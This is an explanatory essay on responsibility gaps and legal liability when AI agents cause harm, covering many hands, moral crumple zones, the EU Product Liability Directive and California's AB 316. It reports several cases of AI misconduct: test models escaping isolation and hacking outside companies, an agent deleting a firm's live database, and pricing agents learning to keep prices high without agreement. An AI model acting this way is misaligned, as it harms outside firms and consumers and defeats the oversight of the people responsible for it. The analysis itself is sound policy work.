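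Adaptation mainly makes the knowledge condition harder to meet. If the refund firm lets its support agent learn from every conversation, the firm may not know what the agent will offer next month, but it can still cap the agent's spending or switch it off. Interaction between agents with different owners also makes the control condition harder to meet. For example, no single trading firm could have stopped the Flash Crash. Interaction can also keep owners from foreseeing the outcome even when their agents don't learn, as happened with the two Amazon booksellers.

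The argument depends on how much foresight blame requires. Matthias doesn't think statistics are enough, since knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But people often blame someone who knew only the odds, such as a driver who speeds past a school without knowing whether a child will step into the road.

### Many hands

Responsibility can also be unclear when no machine is involved. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples, recounted in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives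 had worked on it that the responsibility of key individuals was hard to see.

AI agents involve even more people. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that no participant has a complete view of the risks, and that outside companies often maintain the tools that agents use. In the lift case, nobody had enough knowledge or control to be responsible. With AI agents, several people may each have enough to be responsible for part of the outcome, though nobody is responsible for all of it.

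Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that individuals can be held responsible for more than they usually admit. The excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" can't be valid, because if everyone involved used it, nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is often a poor excuse too. An executive can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Still, the damage from something like a large oil spill can exceed what the individuals involved could reasonably answer for, even when their faults are added together.

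In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) state a similar shortfall as a theorem. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individuals: nobody is responsible without having contributed, nobody's share exceeds what they could foresee, at least one person or agent has a substantial share, and the shares cover the whole outcome. In their model, no division can meet all four once people and AI agents influence one another in a loop and the agents are autonomous enough. In a simplified case with four participants in the loop, if foresight limits each to a 20% share, the shares add up to at most 80%.

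Better audits can't resolve this contradiction while the agents remain as autonomous as they are. Giving up the last condition would resolve it, but that means accepting that part of a harm may be nobody's fault, which is close to what Matthias concluded. Tibebu and Shemtaga would prefer to hold groups collectively accountable.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the lift argument covers only one of four gaps.

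| Gap | Who is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented a crash involving an automated car |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to others | A doctor can't explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to the patient |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A government relies on a private company's system that outsiders can't examine |
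| Active responsibility | Someone aware of a duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | A manager considers only the technical benefits of a system |

The gaps have different causes, so closing one may leave the others open. Better logs might help the refund firm explain why it withdrew an offer, but they wouldn't make anyone look for clashes between its agents. The gaps also affect one another, because people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to prevent harm.

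### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes a person is blamed far more than their control over events justifies. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, at the expense of the nearest operator.

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. Operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but their control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and the reading they relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it. All 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused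 on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

The operators made serious mistakes in both cases, so the question is how much of the blame they deserved. The Therac-25 is a counterexample, because the press blamed the machine. Its operators couldn't have known it was malfunctioning, and investigators had worked on the causes for months before the story became public. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. A few selected accidents can't show how common crumple zones are.

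People who oversee an AI system might not shift responsibility to its developer, even when the system restricts their choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated drone through ten critical situations. An AI system left each person with all six possible actions, or with four, two or one of them. Participants with one option held the AI's developer no more responsible than those with all six did.

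### Replies to the argument

Deploying an unpredictable system is a choice for which people may be responsible. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace an agent's decision to delete a company's live systems back to the people who set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without proper warnings. This argument is good when a firm ignored a known danger, but weaker when the firm took a reasonable risk, such as by releasing a diagnostic system that saves many patients and occasionally harms one.

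According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller compare such harms to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts that nobody is to blame for some collapses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that, while engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, it is still unclear what it means for AI. Their objection seems particularly strong for interacting agents, since a firm can't test its agent against agents it can't see.

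People can also accept responsibility in advance, as part of a role. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent answers her email. She sets its rules and values beforehand, decides when it must consult her, and later reviews its logs and revises the rules. Suppose it sends unpublished results to a journalist. She must answer for this even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this "strict moral answerability". By reviewing the logs, she can also find out whether she forgot to include a rule about confidentiality or the agent broke one.

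The journalist would know whom to ask, and nobody would have to prove fault first. But the researcher can set rules only for her own agent. A firm could also give such a role to a junior employee with no power to change anything, which would create a moral crumple zone in advance.

Another possibility is to hold organisations responsible as groups. A firm can usually pay more compensation than an employee, and it can change its own procedures. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) supports this but objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because careful and careless members then get the same treatment. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for this reason. The commission's report stated that "information was not shared" without naming who should have shared it, so reformers couldn't tell whose job to redesign.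 Group responsibility is also hard to extend to rival firms, which have no shared procedure for making decisions.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests developing ways to hold an AI agent itself accountable, or an entity associated with it, such as its owner. Holding the agent accountable could help when nobody can find an owner. Medsker and Virmani think treating current AI as morally autonomous is a category mistake that hides the decisions people made.

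Even if nobody deserves blame, someone can still explain and repair the harm. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. The technician isn't responsible, so society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents through taxes and insurance. Douglas and colleagues base the moral duty to compensate on blame, but there are other grounds for it. A firm that profits from a risk can fairly bear its costs, even if it took every precaution.

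This reply probably helps victims the most, but it leaves them without a proper target for their resentment, and a firm that finds the payments cheap may take less care. A firm also can't fully explain a loss if it has only half the logs.

### A shortage caused by two agents

Suppose a pharmacy has an agent that orders medicines, and a wholesaler has an agent that decides how much to send each customer. Both firms tested their agents properly. The pharmacy's agent makes up for a short delivery by ordering more the next week. Since its last test, the wholesaler's agent has learned that a sudden jump in orders usually means hoarding, so it sends less to customers whose orders jump. Neither firm can see the rules the other's agent follows, and nobody in the trade has seen two agents clash like this before.

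The pharmacy needs 100 packs of a heart medicine a week. One week a lorry breaks down and only 80 arrive. The pharmacy's agent orders 120 the next week, but the wholesaler's agent treats the larger order as possible hoarding, and only 60 arrive. The pharmacy is now 60 packs behind, so its agent orders 160, but only 40 arrive. After three weeks the pharmacy has received 180 packs instead of 300, and a patient has had to spend 600 euros on an emergency supply.

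On the original argument, nobody is to blame. The wholesaler didn't know what its agent had learned, and the pharmacy couldn't change that agent. But by Thompson's standard, the wholesaler needn't have foreseen this particular loop to be to blame. It may be enough that an agent which rations essential medicines was likely to cut off some honest customers. If the wholesaler had no one to check large cuts, it deserves some blame for that. If it had a sensible check that failed anyway, perhaps nobody is to blame. That excuse won't hold in the next shortage, because both firms can foresee it.

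Many people contributed to the shortage. An engineer decided how the wholesaler's agent would learn, a manager approved it, and another company supplied the model. Yet the patient will probably complain to the pharmacist, who can see the empty shelf but has no authority to overrule the ordering agent.

If each firm had named someone to answer for its agent, the patient might have received two accurate explanations of sensible policies, but neither would have explained the shortage. One person would need both logs to explain it. Unlike rival firms, a pharmacy and its wholesaler have a contract, so they could agree in advance to share records and compensate patients jointly. The pharmacy could then pay the 600 euros at once and split the cost with the wholesaler later.

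If both firms took reasonable care, it seems fairest to conclude that nobody deserves blame for the first shortage, but the patient is still owed an explanation and the money. The firms could have closed the gap in active responsibility beforehand by making it someone's job to watch how the two agents affected each other.

### Naming people before deployment

An assessor can't determine in advance who will deserve blame. But before the agents go into use, the assessor can require the firm to name who must explain a harm, who must repair it and who may refuse deployment.

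The person who must explain a harm needs access to the agent's logs and a contractual right to see the other firm's relevant records after the harm occurs. The pharmacy and the wholesaler could jointly name one person to explain shortages that involve both agents. In an open environment, where a firm has no contract with the owners of the agents it meets, it can promise to explain only its own agent's part.

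The person who must repair the harm needs a budget and permission to spend it before anyone has established fault. Patients should have to contact only one firm and shouldn't have to wait while the two firms argue about who pays.

The person with the authority to refuse deployment should be independent and knowledgeable, the two requirements Thompson sets for overseers. Someone whose bonus depends on the launch isn't independent, but an outsider may not know enough about the system. The firm could choose someone from outside the project and require the project's engineers to brief them.

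Giving the final decision to one person also helps. Suppose three managers vote separately on whether an agent is safe and whether it is useful. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but useless, and the third thinks it is useful but unsafe. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the firm deploys an agent that two of the three managers would have rejected. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports that Braham and van Hees showed that a procedure like this can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility only if one person determines the outcome. Responsibility is fragmented when different people answer for different parts of the result. The other managers can still give advice.

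The assessor should check that these people have the powers their duties require. During a trial, the assessor could ask them to retrieve a log, make a small payment and halt the launch without anyone else's permission. If they can't, the firm may only have named people to take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. If nobody with the necessary power will accept one of these duties, the firm has a good reason not to deploy the agents.

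## Who is legally liable

A firm can owe compensation for a harm even if nobody there deserves moral blame, and it can owe nothing for blameworthy conduct if the law doesn't protect people against the kind of loss that resulted. Liability depends on which legal claim the injured person brings and what they can prove.

It isn't always clear whom to sue when an AI agent causes harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists four candidates: the company that made the model, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it a task. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent used by PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent came from Cursor, ran on a model from Anthropic and acted on a cloud provider's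 systems. If two agents interact and each has four such parties behind it, an injured person may have eight parties to consider.

### Four routes to a claim

In a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. When two firms' agents interact, each firm can argue that it tested its own agent properly and couldn't have foreseen what the other agent would do. Courts sometimes relax the rules on causation. In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't prove which of them had fired it, so the court held both liable unless one could show the pellet wasn't his. A court might treat two careless firms the same way, but the claimant would first have to show that both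 were careless.

Under product liability law, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Proving both is difficult if the harm came from an interaction between products that would each have been safe without the other.

A contract claim depends on what the parties promised. Courts generally treat an offer from a firm's software as the firm's own, so a customer who accepted a 600-euro refund wouldn't have to show which refund agent made the mistake. The outcome is less clear when the customer also uses an agent. According to *Agentic AI Part II*, an analysis by the American law firm FKKS, it will probably depend on how much authority the customer gave the agent and whether the customer's setup led others to rely on it.

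In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on contracts made between two programs. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading software made deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed them on the grounds that they were a mistake. The court found that the exchange had broken its contract by reversing them. Software has no beliefs about whether the other side is making a mistake, so the majority considered what its programmer had known. The ruling concerned programs that always respond to the same input in the same way. If an agent learned its own strategy, the programmer's knowledge might be of very little use to a court.

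The last route is regulatory breach. A regulator can act against a firm that breaks a rule, often without proving that any particular person suffered a loss. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can't avoid the FCA's rules just by calling itself a technology provider. Fines usually go to the state, but some laws also let victims claim compensation. Under EU data protection law, someone harmed by unlawful use of their data can recover full compensation, including for distress, from any organisation responsible for the harm. A customer whose bank details leaked could claim even if they lost no money.

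### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, so courts will use both for years.

Software now counts as a product, unless it is free and open-source and is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer. So does a company that substantially modifies another manufacturer's product outside that manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

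#### Harms it leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work isn't covered, nor is data used for professional purposes. A recital also rules out claims based only on financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination.

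This leaves out much of what an ethical risk assessment covers. The customer with the broken washing machine lost only money. An applicant whom a hiring system unfairly rejected would have to rely on discrimination law, and a child who felt deceived by a robot teddy bear would need a medically recognised condition to have a claim.

#### Products that learn or interact

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product's safety, as well as the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. The rule on other products probably covers a hospital's connected monitoring systems, but is less certain to cover a stranger's agent that the product happens to interact with online.

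If a care robot learns to skip a slow safety check and drops someone, its manufacturer is probably liable. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. But this defence doesn't cover defects in software they still control, and being able to supply updates counts as control.

Another defence may matter more for interacting agents. A manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect using the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the manufacturer controlled the product. The test is objective, so a firm can't rely on its own ignorance. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1997, under the old directive, that knowledge counts against a manufacturer only if it was accessible. A firm might argue that the private rules inside a rival's agent were not accessible.

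#### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The AI Act's high-risk duties could count as such requirements once they apply.

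A further presumption is meant for complex technology. If a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that they are likely. The defendant can then try to prove otherwise. The Directive doesn't define "likely". If a court took it to mean more than a 50% chance, a claimant who knew that one of two agents was defective, but not which, might lose against both makers.

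The disclosure rule applies to defendants, so someone harmed by two agents may have to sue both makers to get both logs. The injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to claim generally expires after ten years, even if nobody has identified the maker.

#### Shared liability

If two makers are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim all of it from either one. Suppose an injury costs 90,000 euros and both makers' products were defective. One maker may have to pay the full amount and then try to recover a share from the other. If the other is bankrupt, the maker that paid bears the loss, not the victim.

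A maker can't reduce what it owes because a third party's act or omission contributed to the harm. The maker of a defective agent would therefore owe the full amount even if another firm had contributed by using its own agent carelessly. The maker may owe less if the injured person was partly at fault, but it can't use a contract to limit what it owes them.

#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

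In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for harms outside the Product Liability Directive, such as discrimination, therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules and on specific laws such as data protection law.

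### What California's AB 316 changes

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had successfully used the argument that the law bars. Its main example of the argument failing came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including fees.

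TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three. The claimant therefore still has to prove the rest of the case, and a defendant can still argue that another company was at fault.

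Suppose delivery robots from two firms swerve to avoid each other on a pavement in San Francisco, and one hits a pedestrian. The firm whose robot hit the pedestrian can't argue in its defence that the robot made its own decision. It can argue that nobody could have foreseen the other robot's movement, or that the other firm was mostly at fault.

Suppose a jury finds both firms negligent and assigns 30% of the fault to the first and 70% to the second, which is bankrupt. The pedestrian has $100,000 in medical bills and $200,000 in damages for pain. Under a separate California rule, each negligent defendant can owe all of the financial losses but only its own share of the damages for pain. The first firm therefore pays $100,000 plus 30% of $200,000, or $160,000, and the pedestrian does not recover the other $140,000.

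### The UK regulators' position

The UK regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In March 2026, they took the position that an organisation's legal responsibility stays the same however autonomous its agents are, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*. On 30 October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

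The regulators followed this on 16 November with a letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026) explaining what they expect of firms that launch such agents. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" and points out that the government had not published a position on agents that deal with public services on people's behalf.

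In October, the Information Commission, the data protection regulator still widely known as the ICO, contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about tests and deployments in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the regulator's technology director, Richard Nevinson, as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The consultant Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, emphasises that these were enquiries and that the regulator had not found anyone in breach.

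The ICO also asked for evidence by 20 November to help it prepare a statutory code. One topic was who counts as the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The answer may not be obvious if a customer's agent gives a firm's agent more information than the customer intended. On 24 November, the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) treated both developers and deployers as responsible for their products' compliance. Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring of its new Muse agent.

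None of this makes it easier to prove who caused a particular loss. The law firm Wiggin quotes the DRCF's warning that cascading errors and interactions between agents may make responsibility harder to establish.

### Pricing agents that never agreed

Competition law in the EU and the US bans rivals from agreeing to fix prices, even informally, but generally allows a firm to watch its rivals' prices and respond to them. This leaves a gap for pricing agents, which in experiments have learned to keep prices high without communicating.

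People who agree to fix prices are liable even if software carries out the agreement. In 2015, David Topkins pleaded guilty in the US to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon with other sellers. They had used algorithms to carry out their agreement. An agreement can also be indirect. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which travel agencies had received a message through an online booking system that their discounts would be capped at 3%. The court ruled that agencies could be presumed to have taken part in an agreement if they knew of the message and didn't object.

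Rivals that use the same pricing software are a harder case. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software used landlords' private data to help them raise rents. RealPage settled in 2025 without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to limit its use of such data. In a case about Las Vegas hotels, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the hotels hadn't restrained trade merely by each licensing the same software. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the software shared the hotels' confidential information among them. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 325, has expressly banned the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and has made such claims easier to bring.

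If rival firms build separate agents that learn on their own to keep prices high, there may be no agreement to prove. Customers who overpaid would then probably have no claim. A firm would be in a much weaker position if it knew about the pattern and discussed it with a rival, or if it designed its agent to signal future prices.

The UK's competition authority can investigate a whole market and order changes without finding that any firm broke the law. It could limit how often firms change their prices, which might make it harder for agents to punish price cuts. But such an order applies only to the future and doesn't compensate anyone.

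### Models that reached outside systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models it was testing had left their isolated environment and accessed the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had also hacked companies during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

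In each case the developer had also run the test, so it was the obvious company to hold responsible. It is less clear which law would make the developer pay. The Product Liability Directive doesn't help the victims because they were companies. Computer crime laws often require a person who knew that the access was unauthorised, and perhaps nobody at the developer did.

Negligence seems the most promising claim. A victim could seek the cost of investigating and repairing its systems by arguing that a careful developer would have isolated its models better. Under AB 316, a developer sued in California couldn't argue in its defense that the model had acted by itself. It could still argue that it hadn't foreseen the escape, but each public report of an escape weakens that argument for the next developer.

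Legal experts disagree about how far the AI Act applies to such tests. The European Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run. Since August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act largely concerns products on the market, and some of these models weren't. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

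Gori raises a similar question about the Product Liability Directive, which could matter if an escaped model injured someone. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves it never put the product on the market or into service. A developer could argue that its model escaped against the developer's will. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this defence or also examine what the developer had done to prevent the escape.

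Reporting duties are easier to enforce. According to Soares, OpenAI failed to submit a report the AI Act required about an earlier incident, which involved the software library service RubyGems in May.

### Who pays for the medicine shortage

In the earlier example, a pharmacy's agent ordered more after a short delivery, and the wholesaler's agent mistook the larger orders for hoarding and sent less. A patient spent 600 euros on an emergency supply. We assume that this happened in an EU country in 2027, and that both firms built their agents and put them into service that year. In a worse version, the patient couldn't find an emergency supply and spent a week in hospital, losing 8,000 euros in wages and medical costs.

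| Route | The 600 euros | The 8,000 euros after an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Probably no claim against either firm | Probably no claim against either firm |
| Negligence | Doubtful in many countries | Possible with proof of carelessness |
| Product Liability Directive | Not covered | Possible with proof of a defect |
| Medicines regulation | Perhaps a fine, but no payment to the patient | Perhaps a fine, but no payment to the patient |

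The patient has no contract with the wholesaler, and the pharmacy probably never promised to have the medicine in stock. The pharmacy might have its own claim against the wholesaler. If the wholesaler promised 100 packs a week, it fell 120 packs short over three weeks. The lorry's breakdown might excuse the first 20, but not the 100 that the wholesaler's agent held back.

Causation is easier to show here than in the case of the three invoice agents. If the wholesaler's agent had sent what the pharmacy ordered, the pharmacy would have caught up in the second week. If the pharmacy's agent had kept ordering 100 packs, the pharmacy would have been only 20 packs short. Both agents therefore contributed, and neither alone would have caused such a large shortage.

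The 600 euros is hard to recover because it is a purely financial loss. English and German courts rarely allow negligence claims for such losses, though French courts allow them more readily. The patient may therefore have no legal right to money that the firms morally owe.

An injured patient could sue the wholesaler as the manufacturer of its own agent. They could argue that software that rations heart medicine should be able to distinguish a pharmacy that is catching up from one that is hoarding. The wholesaler might reply that nobody in the trade had seen two agents clash like this. This defence would probably not be enough, because researchers have studied the underlying problem for decades. In 1997, Hau Lee and colleagues described how rationing and inflated orders can disrupt a supply chain.

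The wholesaler could also argue that the missing medicine caused the injury and that its software was too remote a cause. There is little case law on this point. If the patient won, the wholesaler would owe the full 8,000 euros even if the pharmacy's conduct had contributed, though the wholesaler might recover part of it from the pharmacy.

The company that supplied the wholesaler's language model would probably pay nothing. A component maker is liable only if the component itself was defective, and it has a defence if the problem came from the design of the larger product. Here, the wholesaler decided how its agent would learn and handle large orders.

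### Whether the law needs to change

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI largely fits within traditional law. The Air Canada case supports this view, since the tribunal needed no special law to reject the airline's argument. Brinsa reports that US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson also refuses to treat agents as independent actors. But Moffatt's loss involved one chatbot on one company's website. When several companies' agents interact, the main difficulty is proof, and a court can't solve it by ruling that software isn't a person.

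Others think that developers escape too easily. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Just Security, 2 December), Rossini (2026) finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. In the medicine shortage, for example, thousands of firms might use the supplier's model, and only the supplier might be able to correct a weakness they all share, yet each firm's design choices may protect the supplier from liability. A small deployer may also be unable to pay. If it has 200,000 euros and causes 2 million euros of harm, its victims recover at most 10% unless they can also claim from someone else.

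Liability is politically important in the US because the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether current law covers rogue agents and that Congress is drafting bills.

More liability could also make developers less open. Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that fear of lawsuits can discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks, since a record of a known danger may help a claimant. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs. The Product Liability Directive reduces this problem a little, because a maker that avoids finding a defect is still liable if others could have discovered it.

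#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that this can affect whether a firm carries on a risky activity. Suppose an agent saves a firm 600 euros a month but causes outsiders 1,000 euros of harm a month, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, the firm pays nothing and keeps using the agent. Under strict liability, it would lose 400 euros a month by using the agent, so it would stop.

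The law would still have to specify who is strictly liable. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes holding whoever runs the model responsible, even if another company made it. This rule is simple and would work for open models whose developers have no control over their use. But a small business running a model would have to pay for harm even when the developer might be better able to prevent it. If two agents caused harm by interacting, both operators would be liable, but the rule doesn't settle how to divide the damages between them.

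#### Insurance and funds

The law on self-driving cars is a more detailed model. The think tank interface points to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability away from the person in the car once the vehicle is sufficiently autonomous. A 2018 British law requires the insurer to pay the victim first, then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under a similar rule for agents, the patient in the shortage could claim from one insurer, and the firms would argue about their shares afterwards.

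Agents that share a model are difficult to insure, though. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a 50,000-euro loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost always pay less than 6.5 million euros a year. But if one flaw makes all the agents fail together in one year out of 100, the insurer will pay 500 million euros that year. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

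Insurance also doesn't help if nobody can identify the agent's owner. In an essay for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that lawmakers should require systems for tracing agents before serious harm forces courts to improvise. She criticises AB 316 for assuming a simple chain of developer, deployer and user.

A compensation fund could pay people harmed by agents that can't be traced. British motor insurers already pay for a bureau that compensates the victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers. The Product Liability Directive lets EU countries set up funds, preferably without public money, for people who can't recover compensation because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. But a defective product must have caused the harm. If a court decided that neither the pharmacy's nor the wholesaler's agent was defective, an injured patient would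 get nothing from such a fund.
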